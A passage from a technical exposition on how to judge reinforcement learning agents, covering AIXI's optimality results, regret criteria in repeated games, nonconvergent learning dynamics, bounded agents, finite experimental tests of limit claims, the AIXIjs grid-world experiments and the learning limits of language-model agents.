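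2. Consider an environment that first plays out the observations and rewards in $h$. If the next action is the one $\pi$ takes, every later reward is 1. After any other action, every later reward is 0.
3. In this environment, $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption.

If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the policies first differ at step 10, their values from the start differ by 0.39. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because a program for it needs to store only the finite history $h$ and one action. The environment also has finitely many states, so the result holds even for much smaller classes of partially observable environments.

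Even in ordinary bandits, always pulling the left lever is Pareto optimal, because any agent that sometimes pulls the right lever does worse in bandits where the left is better.

### What is left of the optimality claims

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is balanced Pareto optimal, meaning it has the highest average value over all computable environments, weighted by its prior. This average is also known as Legg–Hutter intelligence. The result depends on using the same prior for the agent and the test. For example, a tester can put 99.9% of the weight on an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent begins with AIXI's first action, and a reward of 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. With a suitable prior, even a policy that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the highest possible score.

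Leike and Hutter conclude that no nontrivial, objective optimality results remain for AIXI, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They also listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* stresses that it is impossible only for deterministic policies.

Even with a bad prior, Bayesian agents are guaranteed to make correct predictions for the actions they take, and to be asymptotically optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes if their horizon keeps growing. If the horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can trap them in suboptimal behavior even in these processes, although every state remains reachable.

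Hutter also defends AIXI as optimal by construction. In bandit problems, many people accept the policy that maximizes expected reward under a uniform prior as optimal without further proof. AIXI likewise maximizes expected reward, but under a prior that favours simple environments. This position is coherent, but the claim that AIXI is optimal then depends on the choice of prior, which must itself be defended.

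No one has found a way to single out a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the reference machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. The dogmatic machine nearly passes this test. It can simulate the standard machine with a few extra bits, and the standard machine can simulate it with a short program if the dogma is simple. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard. Müller tried to derive a natural weighting of machines from the lengths of the programs they use to simulate each other, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

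Adding exploration, as BayesExp does, removes the influence of the prior in the limit, but an agent that tries everything will press the button. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The fear of hell is justified in environment A and absurd in the bandit, but the agent cannot learn from its data which case it is in until it takes the risk.

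### One right password in a trillion

An agent can have a reasonable prior, face no traps and still be useless in practice. In Hutter's example, only one of $N$ actions earns a reward. If that action is entering the correct 40-bit password, the agent has $2^{40}$ passwords to choose from, about 1.1 trillion. Trying each once, at one per second, takes up to 35,000 years, or about 17,000 on average if the order is random. The agent never makes a mistake after finding the password, so it is strongly asymptotically optimal.

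Efficiency does not reveal the problem either. The agent's regret may reach 1.1 trillion, but it stops growing once the agent finds the password. By the asymptotic standard, this bounded regret is better than the logarithmic regret of an efficient bandit agent. In the 0.6/0.5 bandit, the Lai–Robbins term $4.9\ln T$ would reach 1.1 trillion only when $T$ has about 97 billion digits.

Prediction is much easier than acting. With $2^{40}$ equally likely hypotheses about a deterministic sequence, a Bayesian predictor makes at most 40 mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses. An agent guessing a password rules out only one hypothesis with each wrong guess. Hutter therefore finds that the best general bound for an acting agent is of order $2^{K(\mu)}$ errors rather than a multiple of $K(\mu)$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the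 environment.

He does not count this against AIXI, because no unbiased agent could do better. He also suggests that such a bound could become useful if the agent's early observations contain most of the information about the environment, because then only the part still unknown matters. If the agent finds a note with 30 of the 40 bits, it has 1,024 passwords left to try, which takes 17 minutes. If the system confirmed each bit separately, about 40 tries would be enough. The delay depends on how much each try reveals, and a limit theorem that covers all these cases does not show how the delay differs between them.

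The search takes even longer if another action reliably gives a reward. Suppose that reward is 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$. A guess forgoes the 0.01 and adds less than $10^{-10}$ to the expected later reward, so an agent that maximizes expected reward never starts guessing. An asymptotically optimal agent still has to guess, but less and less often, to keep its value close to the optimum in case no password works. If it guesses at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, it needs about $e^{1.1\text{ trillion}}$ steps to try every password.

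Now suppose that only the correct password earns any reward and that the system locks permanently after three wrong ones. An agent that simply starts guessing has about a 1 in 370 billion chance of getting in. If it fails, no policy can earn anything from the fourth step on, so the gap to the optimum is zero. The agent reaches the optimal value after three guesses, whereas it could have taken 35,000 years if the system had let it keep guessing.

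## Judging agents among other learners and in changing worlds

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the environment follows one fixed rule that the agent can learn. This assumption is hard to meet when the environment contains other learning agents. For example, traders in a market adjust to each other, so a forecast that was accurate last month may fail today. In principle, the traders' learning algorithms together still form a fixed rule that maps histories to observations, but an agent can rarely include that rule among its hypotheses.

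### No regret against a fixed action

In 1957, Hannan introduced a criterion that requires no assumptions about the other players. An agent is Hannan consistent if, whatever the others do, its long-run average payoff is at least what the best single action would have earned on average against the moves they actually made. Hart and Mas-Colell (1999), in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, describe this as having no regret in the long run for not having played any particular action all the time.

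No deterministic agent can meet the criterion in every game. Suppose the agent earns 1 if its choice of heads or tails matches the opponent's choice, and 0 otherwise. An opponent who can predict the agent's choice can always pick the other side, so the agent earns nothing. But one of the two constant choices would have matched at least half the time. Fictitious play, a classic method that gives the best reply to the opponent's past frequencies, can fail in the same way even against an opponent who predicts nothing. It never earns anything if it breaks ties by choosing tails and the opponent alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads.

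Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell proposed earlier, is Hannan consistent. Let the regret $R_a$ be what always playing action $a$ would have earned so far, minus what the agent has earned. The agent chooses each action $a$ with probability proportional to $R_a^+$, the positive part of $R_a$, and can choose any action if no regret is positive. If always playing heads would have earned 30 more than the agent has, and always playing tails 10 more, the agent plays heads with probability 75%.

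A short calculation shows why this works. Suppose that action $a$ would pay $u(a)$ at the next step, with payoffs between 0 and 1, and that the agent plays it with probability $p_a$. The expected change in $R_a$ is $u(a) - \sum_b p_b\,u(b)$. Since $p_a$ is proportional to $R_a^+$,

$$\sum_a R_a^+\Big(u(a) - \sum_b p_b\,u(b)\Big) = 0.$$

The expected change is therefore perpendicular to the vector of positive regrets. The regret for the action the agent plays doesn't change, and each of the others changes by at most 1. With $K$ actions, the squared length of the vector grows by at most $K-1$ per step in expectation, so after $T$ steps the expected largest regret is at most $\sqrt{(K-1)T}$. With two actions and a million steps, this bound is 1,000, or 0.001 per step. The calculation assumes that the agent sees the payoff every action would have given, whereas an agent that sees only its own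 payoff has to estimate the others.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove a more general theorem for a family of such methods. One of its conditions is that the weights on the actions vary continuously with the regrets. Fictitious play violates this condition because it always picks the action with the highest regret, and so switches abruptly between actions.

A related rule compares the agent's current action with each alternative separately. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) prove in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* that if all players use this rule, the frequencies of their joint moves converge with probability 1 to the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint move at random and tells each player only her own part, and no player can gain by playing a different move.

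### Opponents who react

Hannan consistency holds the other players' moves fixed, although they might have moved differently if the agent had acted differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player 0. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move.

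In 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 1,004. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and defects 999 times, and no fixed action earns more against those moves, so the agent has no regret in Hannan's sense. But it would have earned 3,000 by always cooperating. Constant cooperation fails Hannan's criterion, because tit-for-tat then cooperates in every round, and defecting against those same moves would have earned 2 more per round.

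Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that ordinary regret describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of moves while the agent secretly plays another. An agent could reach low regret by "learning how to make its competitors look bad". They propose policy regret instead, which lets the opponent react to the alternative too:

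$$P_T = \max_a \sum_{t \le T} u_t(a,\dots,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \le T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $u_t$ is the payoff in round $t$ as a function of all the agent's moves so far. Against tit-for-tat, the constant defector has a policy regret of 1,996.

No agent can keep policy regret low against every opponent, for the same reason as in the heaven-and-hell example. An opponent that knows the agent's algorithm can punish the agent forever for making its most likely first move. Ordinary regret is then zero, because nothing the agent does later changes its payoff.

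Low policy regret is possible if the opponent remembers only the agent's last $m$ moves. Arora and colleagues make any bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret repeat each chosen action for a block of $\tau$ rounds and give it only the block's average payoff. With $\tau = 100$, a block of cooperation against tit-for-tat averages at least 2.97 and a block of defection averages at most 1.04, so the algorithm receives higher payoffs for cooperating.

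The price is slower learning. If the original algorithm's regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau\,R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

For $R(J) = \sqrt{J}$, $m = 1$, $\tau = 100$ and a million rounds, the bound is 20,100, or 2% per round. The original algorithm's ordinary regret is 0.1% per round.

The definition above also compares the agent only with constant actions. Suppose the opponent defects only after two defections in a row. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 per round and has no policy regret, but it could average 4 by alternating between defection and cooperation. Arora and colleagues extend their method to some richer comparisons, such as sequences that switch actions a limited number of times.

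An agent cannot always satisfy both criteria. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that against some opponents, low regret of one kind implies high regret of the other. Tit-for-tat is one such opponent. Defecting earns a payoff at least 1 higher than cooperating against any given move, so an agent without ordinary regret can cooperate in only a vanishing share of rounds, and its average payoff falls to 1.

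The conflict provably disappears if both players use stable algorithms without ordinary regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves hardly changes its next choice. Many standard algorithms are stable, but tit-for-tat is not. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, two stable learners without ordinary regret end up defecting in almost every round. Neither has policy regret, because a few rounds of cooperation would not persuade the other to cooperate, yet both earn about 1 per round when they could have earned 3 by cooperating.

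### What to demand of a learner in a game

In 2001, Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two criteria for such learners. A learner is rational if it converges to a best response whenever the other players settle on stationary strategies, which choose moves with fixed probabilities. It is convergent if its own strategy becomes stationary, usually assuming that the others use algorithms of a specified kind. If all players are rational and their strategies all become stationary, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

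These criteria don't account for how opponents react. An agent that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma is rational and convergent, since defection is the best response to every stationary strategy, but it would earn only 1 against tit-for-tat.

Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham proposed different criteria in 2004, based on what the agent earns. The designer chooses a target class of opponents, against which the agent must earn nearly as much as a best response would. Against a copy of itself, it must do about as well as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone. Against anyone else, it must earn nearly its security level, the most it can guarantee itself, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent must meet all these criteria with high probability within a limited number of rounds. If the target class contains tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects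 fails, because it earns about 1 per round when a best response would earn about 3. The strength of the guarantee depends on which opponents the designer chooses, just as a guarantee for an environment class depends on the environments in it.

### Why play need not settle at an equilibrium

Convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game can be too strict a requirement. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) consider players who adjust their strategies smoothly over time. The adjustment is uncoupled if each player can see what the others are doing but does not use their payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule of this kind guarantees convergence, even in games with a single equilibrium.

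One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each action with probability 1/2. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the players' probabilities of choosing their first action. Suppose that an uncoupled rule always converges.

1. Change one of player 3's payoffs slightly, from 1 to 1.1. Player 3 must remain indifferent between the two actions in equilibrium, so player 1's probability has to move to $1.1/2.1 \approx 0.524$. The other two stay at 1/2.
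2. Since this is the equilibrium of the new game, player 1 must stand still there.
3. Player 1 does not use player 3's payoffs, so it must also stand still at $(0.524, 1/2, 1/2)$ in the original game. The same holds for every value of $x_1$ near 1/2.
4. Near the original equilibrium, player 1's speed therefore does not depend on $x_1$ when the others stay at 1/2. By symmetry, the same is true of each other player and their own probability.
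5. The matrix that describes how small deviations evolve thus has only zeros on its diagonal. The sum of its eigenvalues is zero, but stability would require all of them to have negative real parts.

The theorem requires smooth rules that use only the current strategies, and an equilibrium that is stable in the sense of step 5. Hart and Mas-Colell note exceptions for special families, such as two-player zero-sum games, where each player can infer the other's payoffs from their own. They also show, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomizes, if the game has one.

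More recently, *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gave each player extra internal variables, with which uncoupled rules can converge to equilibria in which players randomize. Earlier work had already achieved this in a game used as a counterexample. The extra variables can add negative entries to the diagonal in step 5, so the eigenvalues no longer have to sum to zero.

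In some games, no deterministic, memoryless dynamics converge to the set of Nash equilibria from every starting point, even if the dynamics use every player's payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) constructs such games, starting from a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. If every starting point led to this loop, the dynamics would, roughly speaking, continuously squeeze the whole space of strategies onto it. This is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space does not.

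In this case, convergence remains impossible even if the payoffs change slightly and the goal is only an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than some $\varepsilon$ by switching. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the result holds for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09. In games without such degenerate sets of equilibria, suitable dynamics exist for exact equilibria. Milionis and colleagues give an algorithm for constructing these dynamics, but it may take exponential time, which they conjecture is unavoidable.

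If play keeps cycling in a test, the evaluator cannot conclude that the agents are badly designed. The evaluator also cannot conclude that play converges just because its average does, since the play itself can be periodic or chaotic.

### Opponents who model the agent

A Bayesian agent can treat the other players' strategies as hypotheses. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that players who do this eventually predict each other correctly and come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about how the others play. As with AIQI, the condition is circular, because each player's strategy depends on its beliefs about the others.

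The game with heads and tails shows the difficulty. Player A wins if the choices match, and player B wins if they differ. Suppose each considers a list of deterministic strategies for the other, predicts the next choice, and plays the best reply. Both players are then deterministic too. If each player's true strategy were on the other's list with weight 1/1024, each would make at most ten wrong predictions. After that, A would always match and B would always differ, which is impossible. The same argument works for any positive weight, so at least one player must give the other's true strategy no weight.

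Making the list longer does not solve the problem. If it contains every computable strategy, the best reply to it may not be computable, so the list may not include a copy of the agent. Reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices behind AIQI's guarantee, use randomness to resolve the contradiction. Each player can then choose heads with probability 1/2 and correctly predict that the other will do the same.

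*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. The agent can then use what it learns about its own behaviour as evidence about similar agents, such as copies of the same AI model.

Suppose the agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma and believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability $p$. Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other player's, so its expected payoff is $3p$ if it cooperates and $p + 5(1-p)$ if it defects. It cooperates if $p$ exceeds 5/7, and against an exact copy it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Causal decision theory recommends defection even against a copy, because the agent's choice does not cause the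 copy's choice. The two theories disagree about which action is best, and a convergence theorem cannot settle this.

With a grain of truth, these agents come arbitrarily close to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions that nobody takes. To guarantee the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues combine reflective oracles with a prior that favours simple universes. Universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions, so the prior gives them more weight. No computer can run such an agent, but the construction shows that the circularity does not prevent agents from predicting each other correctly.

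### Estimates that keep up with change

An environment may also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose an agent estimates a mean that jumps at step 10,000. The running average of all observations needs another 10,000 steps to halve the error, because the old data still make up half of the total at that point. With a constant step size of 0.1, the agent needs only 7 steps, but with any constant step size the estimate never stops fluctuating.

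A mean that drifts slowly makes the trade-off harder. In the table, each observation has a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, the mean also takes a random step with a standard deviation of 0.01 after every observation.

| Step size | Steps to halve the error after a jump at step 10,000 | Standard error after a million steps if nothing changes | Standard error after a million steps with drift |
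|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t$ | 10,000 | 0.001 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The only rule that converges when nothing changes is by far the worst when the mean drifts, and its error keeps growing. For small constant step sizes $\alpha$, the error's variance is roughly

$$\frac{\alpha\,\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{q}{2\alpha},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the observations and $q$ that of one step of drift. The first term comes from noise and the second from lag. Their sum is smallest at $\alpha = \sqrt{q}/\sigma$, which is 0.01 in the table.

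Consistency has no clear meaning in a changing environment, because the estimates have no fixed truth to converge to. An evaluator can instead ask how large the tracking error remains for a given rate of change. The same error may be good at one rate and poor at another, so the evaluator needs some idea of how quickly the environment changes.

### When an agent with finite memory has converged

Even in a fixed environment, an agent running on a real computer cannot keep shrinking its step sizes forever. Adding less than about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to a 32-bit floating-point number near 1 does not change it. A running average near 1 with errors of size 1 therefore stops changing after about 17 million updates. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, call an agent bounded if it has finitely many internal states, where a state includes everything the agent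 stores, such as estimates, step sizes and memory. They leave open whether Q-learning with finitely many internal states can still converge as it does in the classical theorem.

They propose two definitions of convergence suited to such agents. The first concerns behaviour and uses the minimal size $c_t$, which is the smallest number of states needed to reproduce the agent's behaviour from any history of at least $t$ steps onwards. The limit of $c_t$ as $t$ grows is the limiting size.

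For example, suppose a bandit agent pulls the left lever once and then the right lever once. It then chooses the right lever forever if only that one paid, and the left lever forever otherwise. It needs five states: one for the first pull, two for the second (since it must remember whether the left lever paid), and one for each final choice. After one pull it needs at most three states, and after two pulls it needs only one, so the limiting size is 1. The agent's behaviour converges even though, with success rates of 0.6 for the left lever and 0.5 for the right, it settles on the worse lever with probability 20%.

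The definition covers every history with positive probability, however unlikely. An agent that pulls the left lever until its first failure and then pulls the right lever forever has a limiting size of 2. It almost surely ends up pulling only the right lever, but after any number of steps there is still a small chance that the left lever has never failed.

The second definition concerns performance. An agent can be in the same internal state at two different times but have different expected future performance. The distortion $\delta_t$ is the largest such difference between any two times at or after step $t$, and the limiting distortion is its limit as $t$ grows. Suppose an agent with a single internal state alternates between two rooms, earning 1 when it leaves the first and $-1$ when it leaves the second. If performance means the next reward, the distortion is 2 at every step, because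 the agent is in the same state in both rooms but its next reward differs by 2. If performance means the long-run average reward, the distortion is 0, because the average is 0 from either room.

Both limits exist for every bounded agent in every environment. The minimal size never increases and is a whole number of at least 1, so it eventually stops falling. The distortion never increases or falls below zero, so it also has a limit, but it may never reach it. If the agent has infinitely many states, for example because it keeps an exact count of its steps, its minimal size may be infinite at every step.

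Abel and colleagues show that in general environments either kind of convergence can come first. They also show that an agent in a Markov decision process has zero distortion from the first step if it always stores its latest observation. Zero distortion therefore does not mean that the agent has finished learning or performs well. In such a process, it may only mean that the agent's internal state captures what its future performance depends on. To judge the agent's performance, an evaluator still has to compare its rewards with the optimum.

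### Whether convergence should be the goal

Some researchers reject the idea that a learning agent should converge to a fixed policy. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that once an agent has found a fixed optimal policy, it has no more reason to learn. They also cite the "big world hypothesis" that the real world is so much more complex than any agent in it that the world always appears to change unpredictably. An agent in the real world also cannot return to an earlier state and try again, as it can in the episodic games that researchers often use as tests.

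They therefore want to judge an agent by how it responds to its experience, and propose a criterion called hindsight rationality. At each step, they compare the agent's expected return with the return it could have expected if it had applied some systematic change to its policy from that point on. Write $G_t$ for the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, $h_t$ for the history so far and $\phi$ for the change. The average regret is

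$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[G_t \mid \phi, h_t] - \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h_t]\Big).$$

The agent is hindsight rational for a set of changes if none of these regrets stays above zero in the limit. In the simplest case, each change replaces the agent's policy with a fixed one.

Unlike Hannan consistency, this criterion accounts for how an opponent would react in the near future. Suppose an agent always defects against tit-for-tat, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a long horizon. In a typical round, it can expect a discounted return of 10. If it cooperated from then on, it would earn 0 once and then 3 per round, for a return of 27, so its regret is about 17. But against an opponent that never forgives a defection, the same agent has no regret after the first round, because cooperation would no longer help. From then on, neither this criterion nor asymptotic optimality counts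 the lasting loss caused by the first defection.

Bowling and Elelimy answer several objections, including that nobody can observe what a different policy would have earned. They reply that an agent can estimate this by reweighting its own data, as long as it chooses its policies randomly enough. But the estimates can be very noisy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, 99% of the discount weight falls on the next 44 steps. An agent that picks each of two actions with probability 1/2 at every step has about a one in 18 trillion chance of playing a given action 44 times in a row. To get usable estimates, it would have to commit to a policy for many steps at a time.

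Another objection is that a different policy would have led the agent into different situations. Policy regret accounts for this, but Bowling and Elelimy compare policies only in the situations the agent encountered, because the alternative history is unknowable. They consider it debatable whether this comparison is natural.

The case against fixed policies also does not apply to some older criteria. Asymptotic optimality, for example, allows the optimal policy to keep responding to new data, and the agent Inq achieves it without assuming that any situation recurs. Having a limiting size does not distinguish continual learners from other agents either, because every bounded agent has a limiting size, including an agent that tracks a drifting mean forever.

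Bowling and Elelimy concede that hindsight rationality cannot rank agents. Two agents in the same environment soon face different situations, so the one with less regret may have ended up where there was little to gain. For benchmarks, they accept that researchers may still have to compare expected discounted rewards.

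## Testing a claim about the limit with finite experiments

Suppose agent A follows KL-UCB in the 0.6/0.5 bandit forever, while agent B follows it for a million steps and then pulls the worse lever forever. A is efficient, but B's regret grows by 0.1 at every step after the switch. Over the first million steps, both agents choose each lever with the same probability. Any test that uses only those steps and accepts A 95% of the time therefore also accepts B 95% of the time.

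A finite run can also make an efficient agent look inefficient. An agent that pulls the worse lever for a million steps and then starts KL-UCB is efficient, because its early loss of 100,000 becomes negligible when divided by $\ln T$ as $T$ grows. No finite run can therefore confirm or refute a claim about the limit. A longer run would expose B but not an agent that switches later, and more runs of the same length don't help.

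Few real programs contain such a switch, but slow convergence causes the same problem. After a million steps of one-state Q-learning, the agent with step size $1/t$, which converges, still looked much like the one with step size $1/t^2$, which does not converge.

### What a finite run can test

If a theorem covers the agent, an evaluator can rely on the proof for the agent's behavior in the limit and check the theorem's assumptions. She can test many of them directly, such as whether rewards are independent or whether the agent can return to every state. Other assumptions are about the limit, such as the condition that the agent tries every action infinitely often. A finite run can only show that the agent is still trying every action, so she has to read the code to check this condition.

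An experimenter can measure how fast regret grows over a stated range of steps and count the runs that fail by a definition fixed in advance. These results hold only for the tested range and environments, but they don't depend on a proof.

A finite experiment can contradict a bound with explicit constants. For regret matching with two actions, the expected largest regret after a million steps is at most 1,000. If the average over many runs is clearly above that, say 1,500, the program contains an error or the payoffs violate an assumption.

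### A test procedure

1. Write down a finite claim before running anything. For example: "In these ten bandits, regret grows logarithmically between 10,000 and a million steps in at least 99% of runs."
2. Choose environments whose optimum is known, and make the runs long enough. An agent needs about $2/\Delta^2$ pulls of each arm to detect a gap of $\Delta$, so with five arms and a gap of 0.2 it needs about 250 steps before we can expect much of it.
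3. Calculate regret from the agent's actions, using the known mean rewards. In the 0.6/0.5 bandit, chance alone gives the total reward over a million steps a standard deviation of about 490, while an efficient agent's regret is around 70. Estimating that regret from rewards with a standard error of 7 would take 4,900 runs. Counting the pulls of the worse lever and multiplying by 0.1 removes this noise.
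4. Plot regret against the logarithm of time. Logarithmic regret gives a straight line, and anything faster curves upwards. In this bandit, the Lai–Robbins slope is 4.9, which means a further loss of about 3.4 each time the number of steps doubles.
5. Compare regret at $n$ and $2n$ steps, and compare the losses over successive doublings.
6. Run enough seeds (independent repetitions with different random numbers), and report the median, high quantiles and worst run as well as the mean.
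7. Violate the theorem's assumptions one at a time, for instance by making rewards correlated, and repeat the test.

The table shows what to expect in step 5.

| Regret grows like | Regret at $2n$ divided by regret at $n$, for $n = 1{,}000$ | The same for $n$ = 1 million | Loss in each doubling, relative to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $\sqrt{T}$ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
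| $\ln T$ | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1 |

The last column is useful because a large early loss can hide later growth. Suppose an agent loses 1,000 at the start and 0.0001 per step from then on. Its regret is 1,100 at one million steps and 1,200 at two million, a ratio of 1.09, so its growth looks almost logarithmic. But its losses over successive doublings from one million steps are 100, 200 and 400, which shows that its regret is growing linearly.

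Quantiles matter when a few runs fail completely. Suppose 1% of runs get stuck on the worse lever, as a greedy agent can, and the rest have logarithmic regret of about 70 at a million steps. The median run then has a doubling ratio of 1.05, so an evaluator who reported only the median would call the agent efficient. The mean regret is about 1,070 and has a ratio of 1.94, because the stuck runs contribute 1,000 of it, but the mean alone doesn't show that 99 runs in 100 went well.

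If 1% of runs get stuck, an experimenter who tries 100 seeds has a 37% chance of seeing no stuck run ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). She needs about 300 seeds to see at least one with 95% probability. If none of $N$ runs gets stuck, the failure rate is below roughly $3/N$ with 95% confidence. This approximation works for $N$ above about 30. For 10 runs the exact limit is 26%, so ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of one in four.

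Fan and Glynn describe rare disasters of efficient agents, the rarest of which won't appear in any practical number of random seeds. The evaluator can instead start the agent from an unlucky history, such as 20 failures in a row on the better lever, measure how long it takes to recover, and calculate the probability of that history separately.

### The AIXIjs experiments

Theorists proved limit results about AIXI and related agents for years before anyone compared the agents in practice. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) made that comparison in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, using AIXIjs, an open-source program that approximates these agents in small grid worlds.

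The standard test was a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and could move in four directions or stand still. It saw only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. Stepping on an empty tile gave a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gave −10. One tile held a dispenser that looked like an empty tile but gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent was on it. The known optimal policy is to go to the dispenser and stay there, for an average reward of 75 per step.

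In the simplest version, the agent knew the maze and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location. It started with one hypothesis per tile, all equally likely. Each agent planned six steps ahead using 600 simulated futures, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The results are averages over 50 runs.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, but it performed worse than an AIXI-like Bayesian agent that has no such guarantee. Aslanides (2016) reports in *AIXIJS*, the thesis behind the software, that none of its 50 Thompson sampling runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps.

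Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons why Thompson sampling does worse than the Bayesian agent. When it draws a hypothesis, it goes to the tile where that hypothesis predicts a payout and waits there for a whole planning period, although one or two steps without a payout would usually be enough reason to move on. It also plans only six steps ahead, so it cannot find a route to more distant tiles, as in the tests of Inq. At most 28 of the 100 tiles are within six steps of the corner, so at least 72% of first draws pick a tile it cannot plan a route to. The Bayesian agent averages over all hypotheses, so it keeps moving towards tiles it has not visited.

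This result does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the agent plans for its effective horizon. The tested agent planned only six steps ahead, far short of that horizon, and any computationally feasible implementation would also violate the assumption. The gap between the agents also depended on which resource the experimenters held fixed. Thompson sampling plans with a single hypothesis, so each simulated future requires less computation. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and planned ten steps ahead.

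Other runs reproduced failures that the theory predicts. The Bayesian agent practically stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a 20 × 20 maze with several dispensers, it settled for a poor one and never found a better one. An agent that always acts on the simplest hypothesis not yet ruled out beat the Bayesian agent in a deterministic maze, where its bias towards tiles near the start happened to be right. Aslanides reports that this simplest-hypothesis agent failed when rewards were random. A series of missing rewards never strictly rules out a dispenser that gives a reward 75% of the time, so the agent may wait on the wrong tile.

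The experiments cannot show which agent is better in general. The paper and the thesis report different results for a second model, in which the agent is also uncertain about the maze. The paper reports that the Bayesian agent performs significantly better with this model, while the thesis reports a lower average reward, because the agent kept exploring after it had found the only dispenser. Average reward is also slow to reflect improvement, since it includes every reward from the first step. An agent that wanders until step 100 and then earns 75 per step has an average of 37 at step 200, although its behaviour has been optimal for 100 steps.

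### Where a language model can learn

An agent built on a large language model can learn during training, when an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. During use, the weights usually stay fixed, so the agent can learn only from its context window, the limited text that the model receives before each action. This text normally contains instructions and some of the history.

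Neither kind of learning meets the conditions of the convergence theorems. When an agent learns in its weights, all situations share the same parameters, so the proof for Q-learning with a separate entry per state doesn't apply, and training stops after finitely many updates. The objective also often differs from reward, commonly because it includes a penalty on the relative entropy between the trained model and the original one. If the original model chooses two levers equally often, one lever is better by 0.1, and the penalty has weight 0.05, the best policy under this objective pulls the worse lever 12% of the time. An agent that converged to this policy would still not maximize reward.

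A stronger negative result holds for learning in the context window. An agent with fixed weights, a fixed window size, and no other records has finitely many internal states, and no such agent can achieve sublinear regret in every two-armed bandit.

1. Compare the 0.6/0.5 bandit with its mirror image. In both, every pull can succeed or fail, so the agent can move from one internal state to another in one bandit exactly when it can in the other.
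2. In the long run, the agent ends up in a group of states that it never leaves and whose members it keeps revisiting.
3. Suppose its regret in the 0.6/0.5 bandit grows more slowly than time. Then it pulls only the left lever in every such group that it can reach.
4. It can reach the same groups in the mirror image, where the left lever is worse. From then on it loses 0.1 at every step.

An agent with only finitely many states may still lose very little. For example, it can pull each of two levers 500 times and then keep the one with the better record, which will be the wrong choice with a probability of about 0.07%. An external notebook that can grow removes the limit on states. Tracking two levers for a million steps takes only four counts of about 20 bits each, so how the system around the model stores the history may matter more than the size of the context window.

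Realizability is just as hard to check, because nobody can read a list of hypotheses from a language model's weights.

### Bandits played in the context window

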